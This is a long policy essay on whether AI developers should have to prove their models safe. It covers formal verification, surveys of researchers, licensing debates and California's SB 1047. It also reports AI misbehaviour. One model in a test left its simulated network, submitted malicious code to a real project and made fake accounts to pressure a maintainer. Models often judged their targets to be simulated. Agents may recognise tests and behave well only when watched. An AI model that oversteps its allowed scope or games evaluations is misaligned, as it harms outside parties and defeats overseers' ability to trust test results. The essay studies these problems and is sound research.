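One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model describes how molecular structures cause disease. The specification requires the system to reject any sequence that could help someone make a pathogen or a poison. For each order, the system must verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a set threshold. The strongest result is a proof that covers every input. A weaker one is an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, and the weakest is an estimate of that limit, which improves with more computing power.

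This approach would help with two problems in the other proposals. A regulator would not have to understand the AI system or even the proof, because a few hundred lines of ordinary code can check a formal proof. The developer would also have to state its assumptions, so outsiders could challenge them. The paper compares the change to the history of bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade.

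Researchers questioned whether anyone can do this for a frontier model. Buhl and colleagues listed formal verification among several young fields that might not produce robust evidence and would probably need much more investment. *Affirmative safety* found few formal guarantees of any safety property for frontier systems. Dalrymple and colleagues conceded that harm and causation are difficult to define formally. They also said their most ambitious proposals might be infeasible, though smaller ones, such as verified sensors and remote off-switches, could still succeed.

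The world model is probably the hardest part. A proof is only as reliable as the description of the world it depends on, so the DNA system could approve a sequence that scientists do not yet know is dangerous. The problem is much worse for a chatbot, which affects the world mostly through what its users do. To prove that a paragraph about chemistry is safe, the developer would need a mathematical account of who might read it and what they already know. AI that is better at mathematics could make proofs easier to find, but it would not supply this account.

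Dalrymple and colleagues proposed partial remedies. The world model should overestimate danger where possible. Software should watch for signs that the world model is wrong and, if it finds any, switch to a simpler backup system. A developer could also seek a guarantee for a limited period, which is easier to prove, and then renew it. These measures suit a system with a defined job, such as screening DNA or running a data centre, much better than a general-purpose assistant.

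### Agents that no test can clear

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that better testing would not solve the problem for long-term planning agents, which choose plans by how well each serves a goal over a long period. The main example is a system that learns to maximise a reward. If people might one day withhold the reward, a sufficiently capable agent has a strong incentive to prevent them from doing so.

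Cohen explained on the Center for AI Policy's podcast why it is hard to test whether an agent would escape. Testers cannot give it a real chance to escape, because it might succeed. They can put it in a simulated world and see whether it tries, which works as long as the simulation fools the agent. An agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well, since people will release it only if it passes. Researchers could therefore publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that such tests work, and the results would be irrelevant to the first agent that could recognise a test.

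*Regulating advanced artificial agents* proposes a ban on building such agents, along with strict controls on the resources needed to build them. Cohen wanted to relax the ban once researchers could verify that such an agent was safe. Until then, a developer could not get permission by running more tests.

The argument does not apply to all AI. Cohen thought that systems which only imitate people were much less dangerous. Cohen also designed an agent that works in a sealed room and pursues only rewards it receives before the door opens, so it has no incentive to affect the world outside. Such an agent would be inconvenient for many commercial uses. Cohen regarded the chatbots of 2024 as a hybrid, because they were partly trained to maximise reward but got most of their ability from imitating human text. Cohen also admitted that the ban would prohibit some harmless systems. Its drawbacks therefore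 depend heavily on how legislators distinguish an ordinary assistant from a dangerous planner, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build assistants that can plan further ahead.

### What a developer could show in 2026

By 2026, leading developers could no longer rely on the argument that their models were unable to pose some of the most serious dangers, such as helping with biological weapons. They therefore depended more on arguments about control and trustworthiness, but new findings cast doubt on the evidence for both.

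Control depends on noticing when a model is doing something wrong. On 2 December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The institute's tests of models before release indicated that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. It wrote that developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended".

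One of AISI's own tests had gone wrong in July. In a hacking exercise, the institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Testers had left the model's internet access on and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, AISI (2026) reported, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

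The testers had removed the safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about how often a released model would do this. It is better evidence about the assumptions behind a control argument, because AISI had designed the exercise to take place in a simulated network and the model acted outside it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulations. The model often concluded, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could accept an invalid argument that the targets are part of the test and let the attack continue.

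To make a trustworthiness argument, a developer needs evidence of how a model will behave when it has a real opportunity to do harm. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls this a "significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what a model can do. In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported no confirmed sabotage by the models they tested in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Such a result is reassuring only if the models would have behaved the same way outside a test.

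AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. At least one frontier model had therefore come close to the condition Cohen warned about, although the finding does not show that the model was sure it was being tested or that it acted differently as a result.

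Test results can be much weaker evidence of safety if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations where it does not suspect a test, and never where it does. If it never suspected a test, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 1,000 test scenarios would be about 1 in 23,000. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of them, only 40 scenarios can reveal the problem, and there is a 67 percent chance that the model passes all 1,000, which the developer could report as a perfect score.

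A model that always suspected it was being tested, even in ordinary use, might always behave well. But suspicion can also make behaviour worse, as it seems to have done when Mythos 5 reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated. A developer therefore needs to know both how often a model suspects a test and how that suspicion changes its behaviour.

Anthropic had some evidence on this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) described a method in which an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examines records of its behaviour. A judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 received the higher scores in 43 percent of the records, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. The 43 percent is in one respect more worrying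 than the 96 percent, because it concerns choices that the model's suspicion of being tested appears to have affected. But these two figures come from different tests, and neither shows whether the model would have done something dangerous without that suspicion.

The same uncertainty affects how a regulator should read Anthropic's good results. The company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used passwords or files from outside the environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Some or all of this improvement may be real, but the newer model also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic said made its real-world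 behaviour harder to predict.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as an important sign of failure even when the model seems to think the situation is simulated. Otherwise a company could dismiss every bad result by saying the model did not believe anyone would be hurt. Tests can therefore still provide much of the evidence under the ordinary rule, where others have to prove danger. But a developer that has to prove safety must rely on good results, which are less reliable than bad ones when the model suspects it is being tested.

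Researchers call a model "evaluation invariant" if it behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A developer that demonstrated this could rely much more on its behavioural tests, even if the model nearly always suspected a test. Anthropic encourages this consistency in the document that describes how Claude should behave. But cheema found that Anthropic had published little or no estimate of how much suspicion changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

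## Did other researchers agree?

Many AI researchers shared some of the signatories' worries, but there is little evidence that most of them wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. The *Science* paper had 25 authors and the Beijing statement had 24 signatories, and nobody chose them to represent their field. Several surveys reached many more researchers. None of the main ones asked whether a developer should have to prove a system safe before building or releasing it, although a few questions were similar.

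### What the surveys asked

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked specialists what leading AI companies should do. Two larger surveys went to people who had written AI papers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted authors from six leading conferences and journals. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed a broader group that included people who only apply AI or study its effects. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a smaller group. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, also surveyed its members for a 2025 report. Some questions concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or outdoes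 people at a wide range of mental tasks.

| Survey | Who answered | Closest question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, spring 2023 | 51 of 92 invited experts (55 percent) | Should companies keep powerful models closed unless they can demonstrate that open-sourcing them is safe enough? | 84 percent agreed, 14 percent disagreed |
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 2,778 researchers (15 percent of those contacted) | What speed of AI progress over five years would make you most optimistic for humanity's future? | 35 percent slower, 27 percent current speed, 38 percent faster |
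| O'Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | 4,260 researchers (7.6 percent of those contacted began the survey) | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3 percent named existential risk |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 researchers and engineers (10 percent of those contacted) | When should people build AGI? | Little consensus |
| AAAI, published 2025 | 475 members | Should research aimed at AGI stop until full safety and control mechanisms exist? | 70 percent opposed stopping |

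Only one statement in the survey puts a burden of proof on the developer. It says that companies should not open-source a model (publish it so that anyone can download and change it) "unless they can demonstrate that it is sufficiently safe". It doesn't specify who would judge the demonstration or how safe is safe enough, so an expert who wanted a regulator to approve each release and one who would have been content with a company's own report could both have agreed. Schuett and colleagues suspected that such abstract wording had raised agreement throughout their survey.

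Self-interest probably does not explain the result. About half of the 51 experts worked at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which mostly sell access to closed models and would lose little under such a rule, but academics supported the statement slightly more strongly than company staff did.

Almost all of the experts (98 percent) wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities, and the same share wanted outside audits before deployment. Most (92 percent) also thought a company should pause development if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. These measures are all compatible with the ordinary rule that a company may carry on until somebody finds a problem. Fewer experts (73 percent) wanted companies to notify a government before deploying a powerful model. Company staff were less enthusiastic than academics, although the groups were too small for the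 difference to be statistically significant. A rule that let the government refuse deployment would presumably have had even less support.

Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite, looking for people with a record in AGI safety and governance. Russell and Hadfield were among those who responded. The survey therefore shows what specialists thought, including some of the people making the demand, but is a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general.

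The AAAI result is the best evidence against broad agreement. Most members rejected a proposal close to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. But the question was about stopping research, and it set the demanding condition of full control. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77 percent of the same members prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. A member could oppose a halt to research and still want a company to show that its next product was acceptably safe.

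### How worried were researchers?

The two largest surveys seem to contradict each other. Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5 percent. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. Yet in the other survey, from 2024, only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. More named malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) or job losses (7 percent).

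Both results can be right, because O'Donovan and colleagues asked for only one worry, and a researcher who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of extinction this century may still worry more about fake videos in the next election. They also counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4 percent, and some of the people who wrote about malicious use may have had weapons in mind.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticised the earlier survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported concern that the survey was biased towards alarm. Jan Brauner, one of the survey's senior authors, was also an author of the *Science* paper. But Grace and colleagues were open about how unreliable the forecasts were. The combined forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 17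 years away when they asked the question one way and 34 years away when they asked it another way. The 5 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about the real risk, but better evidence that typical researchers were unwilling to rule out a catastrophe.

Researchers drew different conclusions from this uncertainty. In the 2023 survey, 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but slightly more respondents preferred faster progress than preferred slower progress. Field found that 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have held both views. Respondents who did might support more research and testing but see no reason to hold back a model when the tests are inconclusive.

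Field also found that the least worried participants knew the least about ideas from AI safety, and suggested that explaining these ideas better would help. But the worry could have come first, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Only about ten of the 111 participants were safety researchers, and most of them came from one fellowship programme.

Low response rates make all these figures less certain. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people and analysed answers from about 4 percent of them. If people with strong opinions were more likely to reply, the results could be much too high or much too low.

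Two other studies examined who should be responsible for safety. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the 2024 survey, found that researchers and the British public disagreed about who should be responsible for the safe use of AI. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), 272 specialists from 37 countries considered who should deal with each risk. However, a company can be responsible for safety without bearing the burden of proof, since others may still have to prove that it has failed.

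The general public has been asked more directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64 percent of American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. For AI at the level of human experts, 40 percent wanted a halt until somebody had proved it safe and controllable, and another 17 percent said it should never be built. The institute campaigns for such limits, so an independent poll with the same questions would be more convincing. Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of AI researchers these questions.

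### The case against licensing

Some researchers rejected the idea that safety should depend on proof from the developer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the most sustained case against it. In June 2023, a month after Altman proposed licences to the Senate, they published the essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*.

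Critics of licensing argued that it works only if nearly everyone who can build a dangerous model applies for a licence. Criminals and hostile governments would not apply, and as training became cheaper, regulators would find it harder to monitor every data centre where someone might train a model. A single unlicensed developer could release a model that everyone else could copy. Licensed companies would also face less competition, and if most of society came to depend on a few companies' models, a flaw in one model would affect many products at once.

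This defeats licensing if the aim is to keep a capability from everyone permanently, because one unlicensed developer is enough to ruin the plan. But a licence can still delay the capability for as long as the best-equipped companies are ahead of everyone else, and hospitals and software makers can use that time to prepare. The scientists who met in London in 2026 wanted delays for this purpose.

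Anderljung and colleagues, who proposed licences for frontier models, had also warned about concentrated power, which remains a common worry. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, surveyed 350 experts, who named regulatory capture among their top concerns, fearing that AI labs would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. A captured regulator could accept weak safety cases from its favourite companies and reject good ones from their rivals. But letting companies judge their own models does not solve the problem, because they would then make the decision themselves without needing to influence a regulator.

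### Can a model be safe by itself?

In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor raised a deeper objection in their essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that whether an output is harmful usually depends on who receives it and what they do with it, information the model often lacks. The same email asking staff to click on a link and reset their passwords could be useful coming from the company's computer department and harmful coming from a thief. A model that refused to write such emails would be a nuisance to honest users, and a thief could ask for an ordinary business email and add the link later.

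They concluded that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as in email filters and web browsers that block malicious links. If they are right, a developer required to prove its model safe cannot do so, because the model's safety depends on facts outside it. This differs from the objection that no amount of testing can prove a general-purpose system harmless, because on this view even perfect knowledge of the model would not be enough.

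The objection is strong against demands to prove a model safe in every possible use, but weaker against the kind of safety case Bengio and colleagues wanted, because the developer can include its safeguards and customer checks as part of its argument. It also applies to some dangers more than others. A phishing email is harmless until someone sends it to a victim, but a model copying itself onto outside computers against its developer's wishes is evidently a problem whatever the user intended.

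Defences outside the model also leave open the question of who should pay for them. A hospital has no part in the decision to release a model that hackers might use against it, but unless the developer contributes, the hospital has to pay for its own protection.

### The added risk of open models

The disagreement was sharpest over models that anyone can download. Most experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed wanted a company to demonstrate safety before releasing a powerful model this way. In February 2024, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 23 co-authors took nearly the opposite approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked people who warned about open models to show the "marginal risk", meaning how much risk the models added beyond that from existing technologies such as search engines and closed models.

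Under their framework, an analyst who fears that open models will help criminals has to do several things:

1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
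6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, they found that most had left out some of these steps. For instance, a study showing that a model could explain how to grow a dangerous germ proved little if a library book gave the same explanation.

This is a good criticism of weak studies, and frontier developers later made the same comparison in their uplift studies, which test people with and without a model. But the framework conflates the question of how much risk a model adds with the question of who has to prove it. A regulator could require a developer to prove that its model adds little risk, or require objectors to prove that it adds a lot.

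Putting the burden of proof on objectors is especially awkward for open models, because outside researchers can study an open model in full only after its release. If a careful study takes six months and finds a serious danger, the objectors have met their burden, but their finding doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded.

A rule based on added risk also needs a fixed starting point. Suppose a novice with the internet has a 1 percent chance of completing some dangerous task, and each new open model raises that chance by a tenth of its current value. The first model adds only 0.1 percentage points, which a regulator might reasonably ignore. If the regulator compares each model with the one before it, ten releases could all pass, and the novice's chance would rise to about 2.6 percent. Comparing each model with the internet before any of the releases would catch the total increase,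 but the developer of the tenth model could fairly object to being held responsible for the risk added by the other nine.

The evidence has also changed since 2024. The controlled virology studies that the London signatories cited in 2026 made the kind of comparison that Kapoor and colleagues had asked for, though they do not establish how much more likely an attack has become.

### How much evidence should a law need?

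In September 2024, during the dispute over California's AI safety bill, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science‑ and Evidence‑based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a statement on how governments should decide such questions. The signatories included Narayanan and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for creating ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped start the modern boom in AI. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, also signed, four months after the publication of the *Science* paper she had co-written.

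The group noted that experts disagreed about which risks to prioritise, whether and when they would materialise, and who should be responsible for addressing them. It wanted policy to rest on a scientific understanding of the risks, with a high standard of evidence for measures that were costly or hard to reverse.

Song's two signatures conflict less than they seem to, because the documents address different burdens of proof. The *Science* paper concerns who should have to prove what before a company releases a model, while the 2024 statement concerns what supporters of a law should have to prove before a legislature passes it. Someone can want a future law to put the burden on developers and also want good evidence before that law is passed. This becomes a problem if the evidence never arrives, because without the law, companies may keep releasing models that nobody has shown to be either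 safe or dangerous.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accepted that evidence was irreplaceable but argued that setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They pointed out that companies had used calls for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. Krueger had also co-written the *Science* paper and *Affirmative safety*. A high standard favors the existing rule, which stays in force while the legislature waits. For frontier AI, that rule mostly left people other than developers to prove danger, so demanding strong evidence before changing it keeps the burden on them.

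The history shows that an industry can misuse calls for evidence, but not that the evidence about AI is as strong as the evidence about smoking, which was already strong by the mid-1960s. A legislature that relied on the comparison alone could justify regulating any new technology whose makers asked for proof of harm.

Casper and colleagues argued that regulation should first help people identify, study and debate the risks, and listed fifteen goals, such as registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They did not ask governments to impose licences at once. Most of the goals would require a company to produce information, but few would require it to persuade anyone before going ahead. The researchers found that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do substantially more to gather evidence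 this way.

Their opponents moved in the same direction. Twenty researchers, again including Li, Narayanan and Song, argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) that policy should help to generate evidence as well as use it. They thought disagreement among experts about a risk could prompt policymakers to look for ways to get evidence faster. *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), described "striking divides in the AI community on core issues" and urged policymakers to help scientists form a consensus.

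By mid-2025, both groups wanted governments to make companies produce more evidence, but they still disagreed about what should happen before that evidence was available. Part of that disagreement was about costs. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion. A reporting rule that costs $100 million and would prevent one disaster in ten is worth having if the chance of a disaster without it is above 1 percent. A licensing system that costs $20 billion, mostly through lost competition and delayed products, and would prevent half of disasters is worth having only if the chance is above 40 percent. In general, a rule that costs *c* and would prevent a share *f* of disasters that each cost *H* is worth having when the probability of disaster without it is greater than *c*/(*fH*).

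The same evidence can therefore justify a reporting rule but not a licence, which supports asking for stronger evidence before stronger measures. But the result depends heavily on the figures. Narayanan and Kapoor think licensing would have large downsides and prevent little, so for them the threshold is high. People who think human extinction is a real possibility give *H* an enormous value, so for them even a small probability is enough. More test results would not settle this disagreement, which is about how well a licence would work and how seriously to take a kind of disaster that has never happened.

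Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence. Supporters of a reversed burden rely partly on theory, such as the argument about planning agents that recognise tests. Someone who accepts only observed harm or controlled experiments will find little evidence of this danger until it is close, and may conclude that no rule is needed. Experiments on models that recognise tests have provided some of the missing evidence, but they do not show how a much more capable system would behave.

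### From normal technology to resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor explained the view of AI behind their objections in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argued that AI might transform society as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, and that people should not think of it as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. They expected its effects to arrive gradually, as organisations learned to use it, giving people time to notice problems and respond.

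Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that governments could keep capable models from spreading, so they wanted society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital with secure backups, for example, can recover from a cyberattack whichever model the attackers used. This protection does not require anyone to predict the model's abilities correctly. It helps less against a harm from which nobody could recover, and the likelihood of such a harm remains their main disagreement with Bengio and Hinton.

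Kapoor and Narayanan updated the argument with Bommasani in November 2026, when the three announced STABL, a new nonprofit research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they called advanced AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they thought how fast people and organisations change would limit the pace of its effects more than the technology would. They wanted a broad range of defences, not only making models behave as intended, and called resilience the most neglected.

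They criticised both AI executives and some of the industry's strongest opponents for assuming that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. They thought this assumption led opponents to focus on slowing the technology down. They accepted that slowing down could gain valuable time, but also saw a downside to excessive caution, citing people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

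Marcus and others had held up the FDA as a model for AI. Kapoor and colleagues also discussed drug regulation, but they described clinical trials as a bottleneck that could hold back new medicines discovered with AI, and asked whether testing could become faster and more efficient. This shows that a burden of proof delays useful products even where nearly everyone accepts it, and that it delays more of them as technology finds more to test. It does not imply that drug companies should stop having to prove safety.

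The three took seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, which many people expect to cause explosive progress. They thought there was a "growing chasm" between how well AI did on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first experiments, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents had written. They planned to repeat the tests regularly with better models to get early warning if this changed.

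Their position is now closer to that of the scientists who asked for proof. The London signatories wanted many of the same defences, and both groups expect powerful models to become widely available. But resilience takes time to build, and a developer with a new model and inconclusive tests has to decide whether to release it before that work is done. If the developer may release the model at once, the hospital has to be ready first. If the developer must wait until it can show that the risk is acceptable, it could cite better defences at the hospital as part of its evidence.

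## Which laws took up the demand?

California came closest to turning the demand into law with SB 1047, a 2024 bill. Its first version required developers to determine, before training a very large model, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. Legislators removed that duty and then lowered the standard of proof, and the governor vetoed the final bill. The laws that California and New York passed afterwards require companies to publish information, but not to prove that their models are safe.

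### A safety determination before training

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to models of similar ability. Miotti and Wasil had wanted to stop companies from building any model trained with more than a hundredth of that number of operations.

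Before training such a model, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was one that would make any of these harms significantly easier to cause:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
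- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them
- other threats of similar severity

The developer also had to leave a safety margin and allow for changes after training, including what the model could do if outside experts trained it further. This is close to affirmative safety, because a developer could not exclude the possibility of danger merely by finding no evidence of it.

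But a developer that couldn't make the determination could usually train the model anyway. The developer first had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. It could not begin training if there was still an "unreasonable risk" that a person, or the model itself, could use a hazardous capability to cause one of the listed harms. The same test applied again before release, but only to misuse by people.

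A developer that did make the determination escaped most of these duties, but it carried the burden of proof for that exemption. It had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. The office could review certificates and advise the state's attorney general, but the bill gave it no power to refuse permission. To stop a model, the attorney general would have had to sue and carry the burden of proving a violation.

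One clause lightened the developer's burden further, because a danger that nobody had yet identified would not have counted against the company. A determination was unreasonable if the developer ignored foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its tests, but a risk counted as foreseeable only if another developer of a comparable model, or certain official and testing bodies, had identified it by the time of release.

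The bill described one definite way to make the determination, which was to show that the new model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model already accepted as safe. That would have helped companies that were catching up, but not the company with the best model in the world, the one the scientists worried about most.

### How an exemption came to look like a ban

By 16 April, Wiener had made the positive safety determination optional. The amended text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) changed "shall" to "may" and the determination to a "limited duty exemption". To qualify, a developer still had to reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. A developer that made an honest mistake could avoid a violation by reporting the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and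 switching the model off until it met the other requirements.

Opponents described this exemption as a condition for building a model. They argued in a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, that developers would have to "guarantee" before training that nobody could misuse their models. The California Chamber of Commerce called it a catch-22, because developers would have to decide that a model was safe before training it, but could not test it until it was trained.

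The text doesn't support either claim. A developer that could not qualify for the exemption could still train its model under the ordinary duties, and "reasonably exclude" is a weaker standard than a guarantee. The Chamber was right that a developer would have little evidence before training, which made the exemption nearly useless for a new frontier model.

Some critics also warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that perjury in California requires willfully stating that information is true while knowing it is false. An executive who honestly but mistakenly believed a model was harmless would not have committed perjury.

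In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), proposed abolishing the exemption. To qualify for it, a developer by then needed "reasonable assurance" that its model lacked hazardous capabilities, which the bill said did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The committee agreed with the Chamber that asking for this assurance before training made no sense. It also thought that regulating all very large models as risky and then excusing some of them was illogical.

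The committee's version moved the main decision from training to release. It removed the ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The earlier text also required a developer to "refrain" from releasing such a model. The committee checked a dictionary and worried that this word only required companies to try their best, so it substituted a plain prohibition. The developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, and had to identify tests sufficient to provide that assurance.

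From 2028, SB 1047 would also have required developers to get a certificate from an accredited private auditor before using or releasing a covered model. This was the closest the bill came to a burden of persuasion. The auditor would have certified that the company had complied with the bill, not directly that the model was safe. However, an auditor who thought the tests gave no reasonable assurance could have withheld the certificate and delayed the release.

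The committee's analysis quoted TechEquity, a Californian advocacy group, which had written that the "burden of proof must lie with developers, vendors, and deployers" to show that their tools do not create harm. But the committee insisted that the bill created no state licensing system, and called its requirements the bare minimum.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, presented the change as a clarification. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing injury law and means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

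The August wording changed the test from reasonable assurance, which concerns how confident the developer can be that its model is acceptably safe, to reasonable care, which concerns how the developer behaved. Suppose a company hires good biologists, runs a large uplift study and follows the industry's best practice, but the results still leave a 40 percent chance that the model poses an unreasonable risk. Under the June wording, the doubt would count against the company, because it could hardly claim to have reasonable assurance. Under the August wording, it could argue that it had met its duty by being careful.

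The final bill still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the attorney general would have had to prove the risk in court, presumably by the usual civil standard of more likely than not. Evidence of a 40 percent chance that a model posed such a risk would therefore not have been enough to stop its release under the August version, although the same evidence would have prevented the developer from giving the assurance required by the June version.

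| Version | What the developer had to establish or do | Standard | If the evidence was inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Decide before training whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities | Reasonably exclude the possibility | It could train and release under safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained |
| 16 April | The same, but only if it wanted an exemption | Reasonably exclude the possibility | The same |
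| June, as the committee proposed | Have a protocol and tests showing that its models posed no unreasonable risk | Reasonable assurance, short of certainty | From 2028, an auditor could refuse the certificate it needed |
| August, as passed | Assess the model and take precautions | Reasonable care | It could proceed unless the state proved a violation |

Several other changes had the same effect. Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division from the California bill and gave some of its work to an existing agency. Developers would submit statements of compliance, but not under penalty of perjury, and could file the first one up to 30 days after a model went into use. They would have to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but the final text did not require a favourable audit before release.

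The amended text limits civil penalties to violations that cause death, injury, theft or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety, but it places no such limit on asking a court for an injunction. Brookings considered this amendment, which Anthropic had requested, the most significant, but overstated the restriction when it reported that the attorney general could sue only after a critical harm had happened or become imminent. Calvin noted that Californian courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The state could therefore have tried to block a release in advance, but it would have needed strong evidence of danger.

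The penalties were also modest compared with the harms the bill covered. For a first violation, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million. The bill's threshold for a serious cyberattack was $500 million of damage. A company could also have had to pay damages, which might have been far larger than the penalty.

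The final bill was stricter than many proposals in one respect. The prohibition applied to almost any use beyond training and testing, so a company could not use a dangerous model internally and argue that it had never released it.

### Why the scientists supported a weaker bill

Bengio, Hinton and Russell had argued in *Science* in May that developers should carry the burden of proof. On 7 August they and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, wrote to California's leaders in support of SB 1047. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They emphasised that it had no licensing, required no permission from a government agency before training or release, and relied on companies to assess their own risks.

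These statements were accurate, and they listed what the bill lacked compared with the scientists' own proposal. The four presumably thought a modest law was better than none. They wrote that Congress was gridlocked, and they expected that having no rules when more capable models arrived would be worse than having a weak bill.

They also made a weaker argument, that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for reducing them. But a company with a harmless model would still have had to pay for audits, write protocols and defend itself against mistaken accusations. The argument works only if those burdens are small, which the opponents disputed.

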